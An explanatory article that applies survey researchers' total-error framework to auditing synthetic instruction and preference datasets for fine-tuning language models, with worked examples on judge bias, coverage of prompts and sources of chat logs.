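# Auditing synthetic instruction and preference datasets with a total-error framework

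## How fine-tuning datasets are made and what survey researchers mean by total error

A fine-tuning dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to adjust a language model after its first, general training. That first training, on a very large body of text, produces a model that can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of answering a request. The fine-tuning examples teach it how to respond. Some are instruction data, which pair prompts with answers for the model to imitate. Others are preference pairs, which contain one prompt and two candidate responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. People wrote and judged most of the early examples, but other language models now do much of that work, and the data they produce are called synthetic data.

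Such examples shape what a model will advise or refuse, so it matters whether they match the dataset's target, which is the situations its makers wanted to cover, the answers they consider acceptable, and the judgments of the people they wanted to represent. Survey researchers have long had a similar concern about polls, and they classify the ways a poll can miss its target in a framework called total survey error. An auditor can use this framework to check a finished dataset for one kind of error at a time and estimate how far each has moved the data from the target.

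### One answer and one pair

In an invented prompt, a user asks what to do about their 81-year-old father, who has had two small collisions this year and refuses to stop driving. No answer is simply correct, and a good one has to weigh the father's independence against the safety of other people on the road.

The prompt may come from the logs of a real chat service or from an annotator, a person who writes, rates or compares responses for a dataset. In a synthetic dataset, it more often comes from a generator model, which a developer has given a topic or a few sample prompts and asked for more of the same kind. The answer can also come from an annotator or a generator model. Suppose a generator model writes an answer that suggests a calm talk, then a professional driving assessment, with the licensing authority as a last resort. An AI judge, a model that rates or compares responses in place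 of an annotator, might then score the answer from 1 to 10, and a script might delete every answer that scores below 7. If the answer is kept, it and the prompt form one instruction example.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the answers in instruction data. At each position in an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token in the answer more probable. After thousands of examples, the model tends to write similar answers. Plain SFT has no way to mark an answer as poor, so it trains the model to reproduce every answer in the dataset, including the poor ones.

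A preference pair adds a comparison. The generator model writes another response to the same prompt, this time telling the user to report the father to the authority today. An annotator or an AI judge reads both and picks the gentler response, so the dataset lists that one as chosen and the blunter one as rejected. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) lists the prompt, the candidate responses and the label as the data an analyst typically has. The label would be the same whether the judge picked the gentler response because it was kinder, because it was longer or because it came first on the screen. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still treats whether pairwise choices capture preferences in their intended form as an open question.

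Preference optimization is training a model to favour chosen over rejected responses. One route goes through a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. The usual formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two responses A and B into the probability that a judge prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

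When two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 0.95. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Then they train the language model to write responses that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the labels come from people.

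Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much more probable the response is under the model in training than under a frozen copy made before this training. Fitting the formula to the pairs therefore changes the language model directly, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

Both routes assume a stable probability that one response beats another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that disagreement among raters then counts as noise around that probability. Whether this assumption is safe depends on what kind of error the labels contain, and survey researchers have useful terms for describing that error.

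### From a population to an edited file

Total survey error is the combined effect of everything that makes a survey's result differ from the truth, and chance variation in who is sampled is only one source. Several others contributed to the famous failure of the poll that the American magazine *Literary Digest* ran before the 1936 presidential election, which Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) discuss in *balance*, a paper on software for correcting unrepresentative samples.

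The magazine wanted to know how American voters would vote, so those voters were its target population, the people the poll should describe. It drew its sample from its own readers, telephone lists and club membership lists. The source from which a survey draws its sample is called a frame, and coverage error is the mismatch between the target population and the frame. In 1936 the lists left out a disproportionate number of poorer voters. A frame can also include the same person more than once, which the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), a guide for US statistical agencies, classifies as overcoverage.

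The magazine drew a sample of 10 million people from its lists. Sampling error is the error that comes from surveying only part of the frame. It shrinks as the sample grows and would disappear if the survey included everyone on the frame. The margin of error that newspapers print beside a poll usually covers only this error.

Roughly 2.4 million people replied. From their answers, the magazine predicted a decisive win for Alfred Landon over Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt took more than 60 percent of the vote. Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the prediction's error to nonresponse error, the distortion that arises when people who give no usable answer differ from the respondents. According to that research, people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to mail their answers back. The low response rate did not prove this by itself, though, because the Federal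 Committee on Statistical Methodology warns that a nonresponse rate alone gives no indication of bias and that detecting bias takes a special study.

Survey researchers group coverage, sampling and nonresponse errors as errors of representation because they affect who ends up in the data. The remaining errors affect the quality of the answers and can occur in any mail poll. If the magazine wants to predict votes but asks on its card which candidate the reader likes better, the question lacks validity because it does not measure the intended concept. Even when the question is valid, a respondent may misread it, hide an unpopular choice or tick the first name on the list. Measurement error is the gap between the recorded answer and the one a valid measurement would give. It can come from the questionnaire, the way of collecting answers, an interviewer or the respondent. Finally, a clerk enters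 the cards into a file, throws out those with two ticks and recodes "the governor" as Landon. Errors made between the recorded answer and the edited file are processing errors.

### Why a bigger sample does not help

Each of these errors can push results in one direction or merely scatter them. Matthew Salganik's textbook, in Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework*, separates the two by imagining 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. Bias is the difference between the average of the 1,000 results and the truth. Variance measures how widely the results spread around their own average. The expected squared distance from the truth, called the mean squared error, is the sum:

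$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose 50 percent of a population holds some view, but a poll's sampling frame and nonresponse together make its results centre on 56 percent. The bias is 6 percentage points, and its square is 36. With random draws, the variance is 56 × 44 divided by the number of respondents.

| Poll | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root), in points |
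|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, 100 respondents | 36 | 24.6 | 60.6 | 7.8 |
| Biased, 1,000 respondents | 36 | 2.5 | 38.5 | 6.2 |
| Biased, 1,000,000 respondents | 36 | 0.002 | 36.0 | 6.0 |
| Unbiased, 100 respondents | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 |

The unbiased poll of 100 is more accurate than the biased poll of a million. The larger poll is also misleading, because its publisher would report 56 percent, plus or minus 0.1, when the actual error would be sixty times that margin.

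Surveys with many responses can still be very inaccurate. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compares survey estimates of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination with official figures. By May 2021, a survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was typically no more accurate, by mean squared error, than a simple random sample of two people, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

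*survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that total error in US election polls between 1998 and 2014 was about twice what the reported margins implied, but it qualifies this finding. The factor of two is not a safe assumption for other data, because it depends on how strongly people's chance of responding correlates with their answers. The post uses a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. In a random sample, this correlation is so weak that population size drops out of the error, but in a self-selected sample even a slight correlation remains, and a large population magnifies its effect.

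This makes the assumption behind the pairwise formula look riskier for preference data. Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement between judges, but if most judges prefer longer responses, more labels only make the reward model learn that preference more reliably.

The sum of squared bias and variance is also a simplification. The Federal Committee points out that one source of error can add to both bias and variance, as interviewers do, and that sources can be correlated. For example, very rich and very poor people are more likely to skip a survey on income, and those who do answer make different mistakes. Whether an error counts as bias or variance also depends on what would change if the process were repeated. An AI judge's tendency to favor long responses is a bias if every repetition uses that judge, but if each repetition draws a new judge from a varied pool, the differences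 between judges become part of the variance.

### How the scheme left surveys

Edwards, Maitland and Connor recount in *Measurement Error in Survey Operations Management* that quantifying sampling error had become indispensable to survey methodology by the late 1930s, and that by mid-century statisticians were noting many other errors. Citing a 1989 work by Robert Groves, they credit the total-error view with drawing attention to coverage, validity, measurement and nonresponse. In *Total survey error*, a 2010 review, Groves and Lars Lyberg concede that most surveys never estimate all the components of total error, because doing so places heavy demands on the design. They see the framework's lasting value at the planning stage, where it helps researchers balance costs against errors.

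*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) applies the scheme to digital traces, the posts, likes and searches that people leave on online platforms. It keeps the division between representation and measurement. The platform takes the place of the frame, and its users differ from the general population much as magazine readers did in 1936. Validity becomes a larger problem because nobody asked these users a question. A pollster can ask whether people approve of the president's work, while a researcher who counts friendly posts about the president has to argue that friendliness means approval. Sampling may become a smaller problem, since a researcher can sometimes collect everything on the platform.

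Sen and colleagues also needed new names for some errors. Platform affordances error arises when a site's design or customs shape what people write, as a character limit does. Trace selection error arises when a search query returns the wrong material. For example, a search for "Trump" also returns posts about trump cards. Both errors have counterparts in fine-tuning data, where a chat product shapes the prompts its users type and a keyword filter determines which of those prompts a developer keeps.

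The closest precedent for an audit of fine-tuning data is *Position*, in which Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that collecting labels for machine learning resembles running a survey. A labelling screen looks much like a web questionnaire, with a prompt and a set of closed answers. Labellers have to understand the question, recall what is relevant, form a judgment and fit it to the options, and they may take a shortcut at any of these steps. Eckman et al. argue that both labelling and surveys need accurate answers from people who represent the relevant population.

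Eckman and colleagues illustrate how the second need can fail with a cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes. Such a person is more likely to take a job labelling photographs of possible violations, and also more likely to see a violation where others see none. This causes selection bias, because the same trait affects both who labels and how they label. Eckman and colleagues expect such links to be common in preference data, which consist of opinions. Of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, 22 percent were Filipino and 22 percent were Bangladeshi. This mix is unusual, but it doesn't establish that their labels were skewed. Eckman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from two studies, in which models trained on labels from different demographic groups made different predictions.

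They also described how surveys and labelling differ. A survey asks many different questions and then ends, whereas a labelling job repeats nearly the same question until the worker stops. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, and labellers mostly judge something outside themselves, although "which response is more helpful?" sits somewhere between. The largest difference is that a pollster wants one number for a population, while a developer wants a model that predicts labels for unlabelled cases.

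Bias in the survey sense harms developers even though they never compute a population average. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*. A model trained only on complete cases learns the pattern among those cases, which matches the general pattern only if, for any given input, the chance of having a label is unrelated to what the label would be. The cyclist breaks this condition, and so does any group of judges whose willingness to take part is related to their taste in responses.

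Much of the 2024 argument is explicitly presented as hypothesis, and most of it concerns human annotators. Only a few closing sentences discuss models that label, noting that they can show many of the same response biases. Later work has filled some of these gaps. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives human labelling a formal error model that separates variance due to the item, variance due to the annotator and residual variance. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adopts the view that judgments in RLHF are survey measurements rather than readings of stable preferences, because the interface helps produce them. For AI judges, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a "Total Evaluation Error", named after total survey error. It breaks down the variance in judges' scores, but whether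 the judges are correct has to be established with outside evidence.

Eckman and colleagues also set aside the question of whether the relevant population is a model's users or everyone the model affects. A pollster has to settle that question before drawing any sample.

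## Defining the target and matching each survey error to a step in the pipeline

A pollster can usually state the target population in one line, such as the adults who will vote in November. A fine-tuning dataset needs a longer statement of its target, because its makers choose the questions, the standards for acceptable answers, and the people who judge them. An audit begins by finding that statement, or writing it if the developer never did, because an auditor can't identify errors in a dataset without knowing its target.

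Take a dataset of family advice that includes the question about the 81-year-old father who refuses to stop driving. An invented target for it might read:

- Situations: requests about the care of relatives that adults in Canada bring to a general-purpose assistant. At least one in five should set a relative's wishes against somebody's safety.
- Acceptable answers: any answer that weighs both interests, gets the licensing rules right and leaves the decision to the user.
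- Judgments: those of adults in Canada, with people over 75 in proportion to their numbers.
- Authority: the developer's written safety policy settles when an answer has to mention danger to other people. The panel of judges settles everything else.

The line on authority is there because a judge's opinion and the developer's policy can conflict. When a written specification has authority, a label that departs from it is an error even if it records the judge's honest opinion, but that opinion is what the label should record when a public has authority.

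The words in the target need definitions too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. On the driving question, an annotator who wants information would choose the response with the licensing rules, while one who wants support would choose the response that acknowledges how hard the conversation will be. Asking them again does not expose the problem, because each will give the same label. If annotators disagree because they hold different values, a developer may want the data to represent both sides, but if they disagree because they read a word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

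Outsiders rarely see those instructions for commercial models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the closed nature of industrial work prevents a basic check of whether a model behaves as the specification given to its annotators said it should. An auditor of a published dataset may have to reconstruct the target from the accompanying paper and annotator guidelines, and should say so in the audit.

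### One dataset under two targets

Whether a dataset is good can depend on the choice of target. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes NADA, an Arabic–English dataset with about 2,800 instruction examples and 5,400 preference pairs. Seven experts built it over roughly a year to convey a written framework grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. They typed questions into a platform, which showed answers from three language models, and rated each answer great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable, and then wrote, edited or adapted a better answer.

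If the target is to correct a model's departures from this framework, keeping only the failures focuses the experts' time where it is needed, and the experts are suitable judges because the senior ones wrote the framework. In a blind comparison on 150 new questions, domain experts preferred a model trained with the instruction data in 51.3 percent of judgments and a baseline model in 14.4 percent.

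The same choices become faults if the target is instead to reflect what Muslim users ask an assistant and what they think of its answers. Seven scholars cannot represent the views of these users, and discarding every question that all three models handled well removes much of what people ordinarily ask. If at least one model failed on only 5% of questions, the whole dataset would come from that 5%. Sencar and colleagues rule out this use, saying that the data do not represent the distribution of opinion among Muslim populations and that they did not seek a representative sample of user queries. The favourable comparison does not support this use either, because it measured agreement with the framework.

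### Three distributions and the errors in each

With a target in hand, the auditor needs to know where in the pipeline the data could have left it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process that produces a preference dataset as a product of three probability distributions:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the two responses, and *y* is the label. For instruction data, the product reduces to the distribution of prompts times the distribution of answers given a prompt. The auditor can separately compare each distribution with the target.

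Coverage and sampling errors in the prompts change Pr(*p*). For example, a developer who draws prompts from an office-software chat log will get hardly any about ageing parents. The response distribution limits which preferences a judge can express. If both responses to the driving question recommend a calm talk, the label can't show whether the judge would rather involve the licensing authority. Validity errors, measurement errors and errors in who judges all affect the label distribution.

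The product describes the data before cleaning. Nonresponse and processing add another factor, the probability that an example stays in the finished file, which can depend on everything before it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 instruction examples concern contested moral questions, and a score filter removes 60 percent of those but only 10 percent of the ordinary examples. The finished file then has 720 ordinary examples and 80 contested ones, so the contested share has fallen from 20 to 10 percent. An auditor who looked only at the finished file might conclude that too few contested prompts were collected and recommend buying more, although the filter caused the shortage.

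The label distribution can also conceal its own causes, because it averages over whoever judged. Suppose the target public is half rural and half urban, and that 80 percent of rural people and 40 percent of urban people prefer the gentler response about the father. The correct share is 60 percent. Here are two ways to get 70 percent instead:

$$0.75 \times 80 + 0.25 \times 40 = 70 \qquad\qquad 0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 100 = 70$$

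In the left-hand calculation, the panel is three-quarters rural and every judge answers honestly. In the right-hand one, the panel is balanced, but the gentler response always appears first and a quarter of the judges in each group pick the first response without reading. A reward model fitted to either set of labels would give the gentler response a lead of 0.85 points, when the true lead is 0.41. Recruiting more urban judges would fix only the first problem, and randomizing the order would fix only the second.

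Whether a label is wrong depends on the target. Movva and colleagues report that on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses, refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points at equal length. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request instead lowers that chance by 14 points. The LMArena votes against refusals are accurate measurements if the target is what visitors like, but many of them are errors if the target is a safety policy. Movva and colleagues treated them as errors when they relabelled the harmful examples. They also warn that developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory signals.

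### Who answers and who writes the options

In a survey, a researcher writes a question with a set of answer options, and a respondent picks one. Instruction data fit this pattern if the prompt is the question and the generator model is the respondent. In preference data, the judge is the respondent and the question is "which of these is better?" The generator model writes the answer options, which is part of a questionnaire designer's job.

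The same flaw can therefore count as different kinds of error. If the generator gets the licensing rules wrong in instruction data, the model is trained to imitate a wrong answer. In a preference pair, the same mistake may do no harm, because a careful judge will reject it in favour of a correct response. But if both responses contain the mistake, the judge has no correct option to choose, like someone answering a badly written questionnaire.

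An AI judge's bias toward long responses is a measurement error when the judge labels preference pairs. It becomes a processing error when a developer uses the same judge to score instruction data and delete the low-scoring examples, because the judge is then filtering data, like a clerk who throws out unwanted survey cards.

The roles differ from those in a survey in one more respect, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* sets out. If a survey asks how many hours of television people watch, the true value belongs to the respondent. In labelling it belongs to the item:

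$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

Here *μ<sub>j</sub>* is the true label of item *j*, *Y<sub>ijt</sub>* is the label annotator *i* gave it on occasion *t*, and *ε<sub>ijt</sub>* is the error. Under this model, any disagreement between annotators involves error. For value-laden tasks, the paper also allows each annotator a true label of their own, so that some disagreement is real. The target definition must specify which model applies, and this can vary within a dataset. For example, there is one true label for whether a response states the licensing rules correctly, but each judge may have a different true label for which of two responses is kinder. A generator model's answers must be judged against an outside standard, which is the target's description of acceptable answers, because the purpose of running the generator is not to learn its own opinion of elderly drivers.

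With the roles assigned, each survey error has a counterpart in both kinds of data and a cheap first check:

| Survey component | Instruction-data counterpart | Preference-data counterpart | Symptom | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The guidelines describe a different kind of good answer from the target | The question put to judges measures a different concept from the target's | Judges give unrelated reasons for the same label | Compare the instructions with the target line by line, then ask a few judges what the key words mean |
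| Coverage | The prompt source or generator never produces some situations or some acceptable answers | The same gaps, plus relevant points on which the two responses never differ and groups missing from the judge pool | Some of the target's categories are empty | Sort a few hundred random examples into the target's categories |
| Sampling | Too few prompts or answers for a situation | Too few pairs for a situation, or too few judges per pair | Random halves of the dataset give different figures | Calculate a margin of error for each situation |
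| Nonresponse | The generator refuses, or its answer breaks off | The judge skips the pair, or calls a tie that the developer drops | Losses concentrate in certain topics | Count the losses by topic |
| Measurement | The answer is false or breaks the target's rules | The label follows response order, length or a careless click | Trusted graders disagree with the file | Have experts grade an audit sample, and swap the response order and ask again |
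| Processing | A script cuts text, or a score filter deletes good answers | A script swaps chosen and rejected, or a merger combines datasets with different targets | Counts or labels change between the raw and finished files | Trace fifty examples from raw output to finished file |

An audit sample is a random part of the dataset that someone rechecks with a more trusted method. Several of these errors can produce the same symptom, as with the two routes to 70 percent, so when a check reveals a problem, another is usually needed to find its cause.

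### How far the analogy holds

A poll and a training set have different purposes. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) uses an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming to distinguish official statistics from machine learning. A machine makes bolts, and its owner packs them in boxes of 100. The owner may want to know how many bolts in a given box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average. Official statistics mostly concern the first question, about a population that already exists, while machine learning concerns the second, about the machine and the bolts it has yet to make.

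The meaning of "representative" changes accordingly. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) contrast the two uses of the word. A survey includes rare groups in proportion to their numbers, while machine-learning researchers often include more of them so that the model can learn about them. A family-advice dataset in which half the prompts concern dangerous drivers could therefore be a sensible design.

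This tolerance doesn't apply equally to all three distributions. Puts and colleagues emphasize the relation between input and output, which in a preference dataset means how labels depend on prompts and responses. That suggests an auditor can accept an uneven mix of prompts more readily than distorted labels, provided every situation in the target appears often enough for a model to learn it. Eckman and colleagues (2024) are similarly lenient about judges. The labels on any single item need not mirror the population's views, as long as those views are represented across all items.

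Developers usually test a model on examples held back from its training data. This cannot reveal a mismatch with the target because, as Puts and colleagues explain, the training and test examples come from the same population. A good score shows that the model has learned the relationships in that population, but not how it performs elsewhere.

Synthetic text raises a harder problem because it has no natural population. Voters exist before a pollster lists them, but synthetic prompts exist only once someone runs a generator model, which, like Deming's machine, can keep producing them indefinitely. Their population is everything the generator could produce under particular settings. In survey terms this is a frame, and a larger dataset describes the frame more precisely without moving it closer to the target. The developer has to define the target separately, perhaps from logs of real requests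 or a list of situations weighted by importance. The 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues makes the related point that researchers cannot validate synthetic survey answers without outside reference data. If no humans remain in the process, the evaluation becomes circular.

Errors in fine-tuning data may also interact more than errors in a poll, since one model can write the prompts, the responses and the labels. Suppose errors in the prompts and errors in the labels each raise the share of cautious answers by 6 percentage points. The total bias is 12 points and its square is 144, twice the 72 obtained by adding the separate squares. If one error instead lowered the share by 6 points, the two would cancel, and fixing only one would increase the total bias. Errors can also pass from one dataset to the next because a trained model, unlike a poll result, can generate or judge the next round of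 data. According to the course, errors accumulate and amplify when models learn from models.

Some statisticians doubt that the scheme translates well. Puts and colleagues report that Saidani and co-authors see a challenge in translating survey errors into machine learning, an objection Puts and colleagues call "fundamentally accurate". They add that quantifying the errors is difficult and beyond the scope of their chapter. Gruber and colleagues find the scheme highly relevant in practice but also hard to build into statistical and machine-learning models.

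These are good reasons not to expect a single quality score, but survey researchers rarely get one either. *Linking Administrative Data* (2017) describes total survey error as a structured way of reviewing sources of error, and says it can rarely be reduced to one number. Such a checklist can still show where to spend money. In the rural-heavy panel example, 2,000 independent labels would have a random error of about 1 percentage point and a bias of 10, so the money should go to finding urban judges rather than buying more labels.

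The arithmetic works here because both errors affect one defined figure, the share of judges who prefer the gentler response. Surveys produce many such figures, and *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* puts coverage, nonresponse and measurement errors on a common scale of bias and absolute error, which it presents as a first. A fine-tuning dataset as a whole has no such scale. Training experiments are needed to find out whether leaving out 5 percent of the target's situations is worse than getting 5 percent of the labels wrong, because that depends on what a model learns from each.

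### Other total-error schemes

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a total-error scheme specifically for language model fine-tuning data. The nearest is the Total Machine Learning Error model, which Puts and colleagues propose for supervised learning in official statistics. It keeps the survey division between measurement and representation and follows errors through training, testing and application to new data. For labels, it uses a table of the probabilities that an item in one class is recorded in another. An auditor could apply that table directly to chosen and rejected labels. The table fits instruction data less well, because a prompt can have many acceptable answers and no list of classes. The error model also has no separate step for generating the responses that a judge will compare.

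The map in the 2026 course by Eckman and colleagues is simpler and closer to daily labelling work. "Who responds?" becomes "who labels?", coverage error becomes missing annotators, and interviewer effects become annotator effects. The course adds a question that surveys do not have, which items should get labels, so it covers the pool of items as well as the pool of people. It is mainly about human labels and, like the Total Machine Learning Error model, does not treat the writing of responses as a source of error. Like the 2024 paper, it does not define the target population for labelling, though it notes that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks. NADA is such a task under its own target.

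Research on simulated survey respondents is relevant to datasets whose judges are language models. *Total simulated survey error* (TS2E; Sen, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the survey scheme to these simulations. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), TS2E attributes error to the stages of designing a simulation. Its case study simulated votes in the 2024 US election by giving a model a persona, a short description of a person to answer as. Including attitudes such as party identification and ideology in the persona had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance. That finding would matter to a developer who prompts an AI judge to answer as a member of a particular population, although TS2E does not cover training a model on the simulated answers.

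Suchecki and Florès' results suggest that such a developer should check whether simulated respondents disagree too little. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and asked two models 15 attitude questions. The variance explained by the persona equaled 62 percent of the variance of the human answers with one model and 47 percent with the other. Among the real people, it was only 19 percent. Real people with the same profile therefore disagree much more than the simulations do. Repeating the questions did not restore the missing disagreement in the model they retested, where the variation between runs was only about 12 percent of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained in people. A thousand simulated judges may thus give far fewer distinct opinions than a thousand members of the public.

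*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar et al., 2026), the report of an American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) task force, sorts uses of AI in surveys by risk. It rates simulated respondents as particularly risky outside clearly labelled pretests and exploratory work. When a model codes people's open-ended answers, the report counts the model's instability as a source of processing error, since the model is handling answers that somebody else gave. A model that labels preference pairs does similar work but supplies the answer itself, so its mistakes count as measurement error in a fine-tuning audit.

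The task force proposes four criteria for evaluating each use. Validity is whether the model addresses the intended task, and performance is how well it does that task. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the prompt, input or model changes, and reliability is how consistent the output is across repeated runs under the same conditions. An auditor can apply all four to an AI judge. The Total Evaluation Error framework in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also addresses reliability.

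Rothschild and colleagues wrote for people who create surveys and did not cover training data, but their minimum disclosures would transfer easily. Under these, a survey should state which tasks AI performed, how many human respondents took part, and what validation and human oversight there was. An auditor needs the same facts about a fine-tuning dataset to tell whose judgments its labels record.

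## Checking which prompts and responses the dataset covers

Accurate labels can't make up for situations that no prompt describes or for differences that no pair of responses contains. An auditor can look for both gaps before checking any labels, starting with the source of the prompts.

### Where prompts come from

Many developers take prompts from the logs of real chat services. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, compared seven collections of conversations. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing what they typed. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from visitors to a site for trying and comparing models, and ShareGPT holds conversations that people chose to publish. The users and their requests differ between these frames. About 29 percent of conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M asked for advice or recommendations,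 compared with 57 percent in ShareGPT.

Even a large log may have little on a particular subject. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), researchers searched 3.2 million WildChat conversations, which contained 2.3 million distinct prompts, and found 14,727 about security or privacy. Logs also contain many prompts that nobody typed. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that a single template appears in 81,196 WildChat conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces huge spikes in later WildChat traffic to identical templates for jobs such as translation.

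Logs go out of date too. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a 14.9-percentage-point shift from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. Older logs therefore have fewer messages like "dad 81, two crashes, wont stop driving".

A developer without a log can have a generator model expand a few seed tasks. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early project, Self-Instruct, that expanded 175 seed tasks into more than 52,000 instructions, or roughly 300 per seed. A situation unlike any of the seeds is unlikely to appear. Stock phrases also recur. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) lists "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" among Self-Instruct's common word sequences.

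Expanding a set of seed tasks does not have to narrow the data. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes expanding 639 seed tasks over 15 rounds, with caps on how many tasks could descend from one parent or belong to one category. The shares of different subject areas stayed stable. Caps like these preserve the mix of the seeds, including its gaps, so the choice of seeds still matters. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) reports that seeds with rare topic tags were deliberately included in building Infinity Instruct.

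Developers also try to add variety by asking the generator to write as a particular persona, such as a retired nurse. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared two persona-based prompt sets with two human-written sets in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*. The persona-based sets were less diverse on all five measures. Those measures mostly concern wording, so the persona-based sets could still cover more topics.

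Generator models tend to write fuller requests than people do. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had six models write 118,098 search queries for a British car-sales site. Only 0.9 percent of these had two words or fewer, compared with 47.3 percent of the queries that real shoppers typed. Among queries written by recruited annotators, 0.4 percent were that short, which suggests that anyone who writes prompts on request will write them too carefully. Chat messages are usually longer than car searches, but *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) describes similar differences between real and artificial ones. Real users leave out context, mention their own circumstances and vary in tone, while artificial prompts often read like exam questions.

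Templates are the most repetitive source. The sentence "My [relative] is [age] and refuses to give up [activity]", with ten options for each slot, produces 1,000 prompts about one kind of problem. When real material is limited, having a model rewrite it may be a better way to produce more. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), rewritten records were as diverse as the originals, while chats that a model invented formed separate, dense clusters.

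### Comparing prompts with the target

To find what a particular frame left out, the auditor turns the target into a reference list of situations. The list for the family-advice dataset might have 30 entries, such as an unsafe driver, a relative who refuses medication and a quarrel over the cost of care, plus "other" for anything unexpected. Each entry needs a minimum share or count.

Real requests can help an auditor write the list and set the shares, if they come from a suitable source. Ventirozos and colleagues ranked nine ways of generating queries by how closely the results resembled human queries. Comparing against queries that annotators composed freely gave nearly the same ranking as comparing against real traffic, with a rank correlation of 0.94. When annotators wrote the queries from scenario cards, the correlation was only 0.50.

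The auditor then draws a random sample of prompts and sorts them into the categories. Suppose 48 of 400 prompts set a relative's wishes against somebody's safety. That is 12 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the dataset falls well short of the 20 percent its target requires. Rare situations need bigger samples. Security and privacy made up about 0.64 percent of distinct WildChat prompts, and a random sample of 400 would have an 8 percent chance of containing none. When a situation never appears among *n* random prompts, its true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.75 percent for a sample of 400.

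An AI model can sort a much larger sample, but its mistakes inflate small categories. Suppose it is right 95 percent of the time, both for prompts that belong in a category and for those that don't. A category with a true share of 2 percent will then seem to have nearly 7 percent:

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.068$$

A person should therefore recheck some prompts from inside and outside each small category.

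Near-duplicates can also make a category look fuller than it is. Exact matching catches few of them, because templates usually change a name or a number. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) grouped prompts that shared their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. *Flipping the Dialogue* counted seven-word sequences in opening messages and inspected the most frequent ones by hand. Paraphrases may share no long sequence, so finding them requires comparing meanings.

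The rule for removing repeated and templated text greatly affects how many conversations remain. LMSYS-Chat-1M has about 770,000 English conversations. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) removed templates and any opening message that occurred more than three times, which left 295,000. Suh and Chang removed exact repeats, texts that also appeared in other datasets, and templates whose word sequences occurred more than 100 times, which left 415,000. An audit should state its rule and give each category's share before and after removal.

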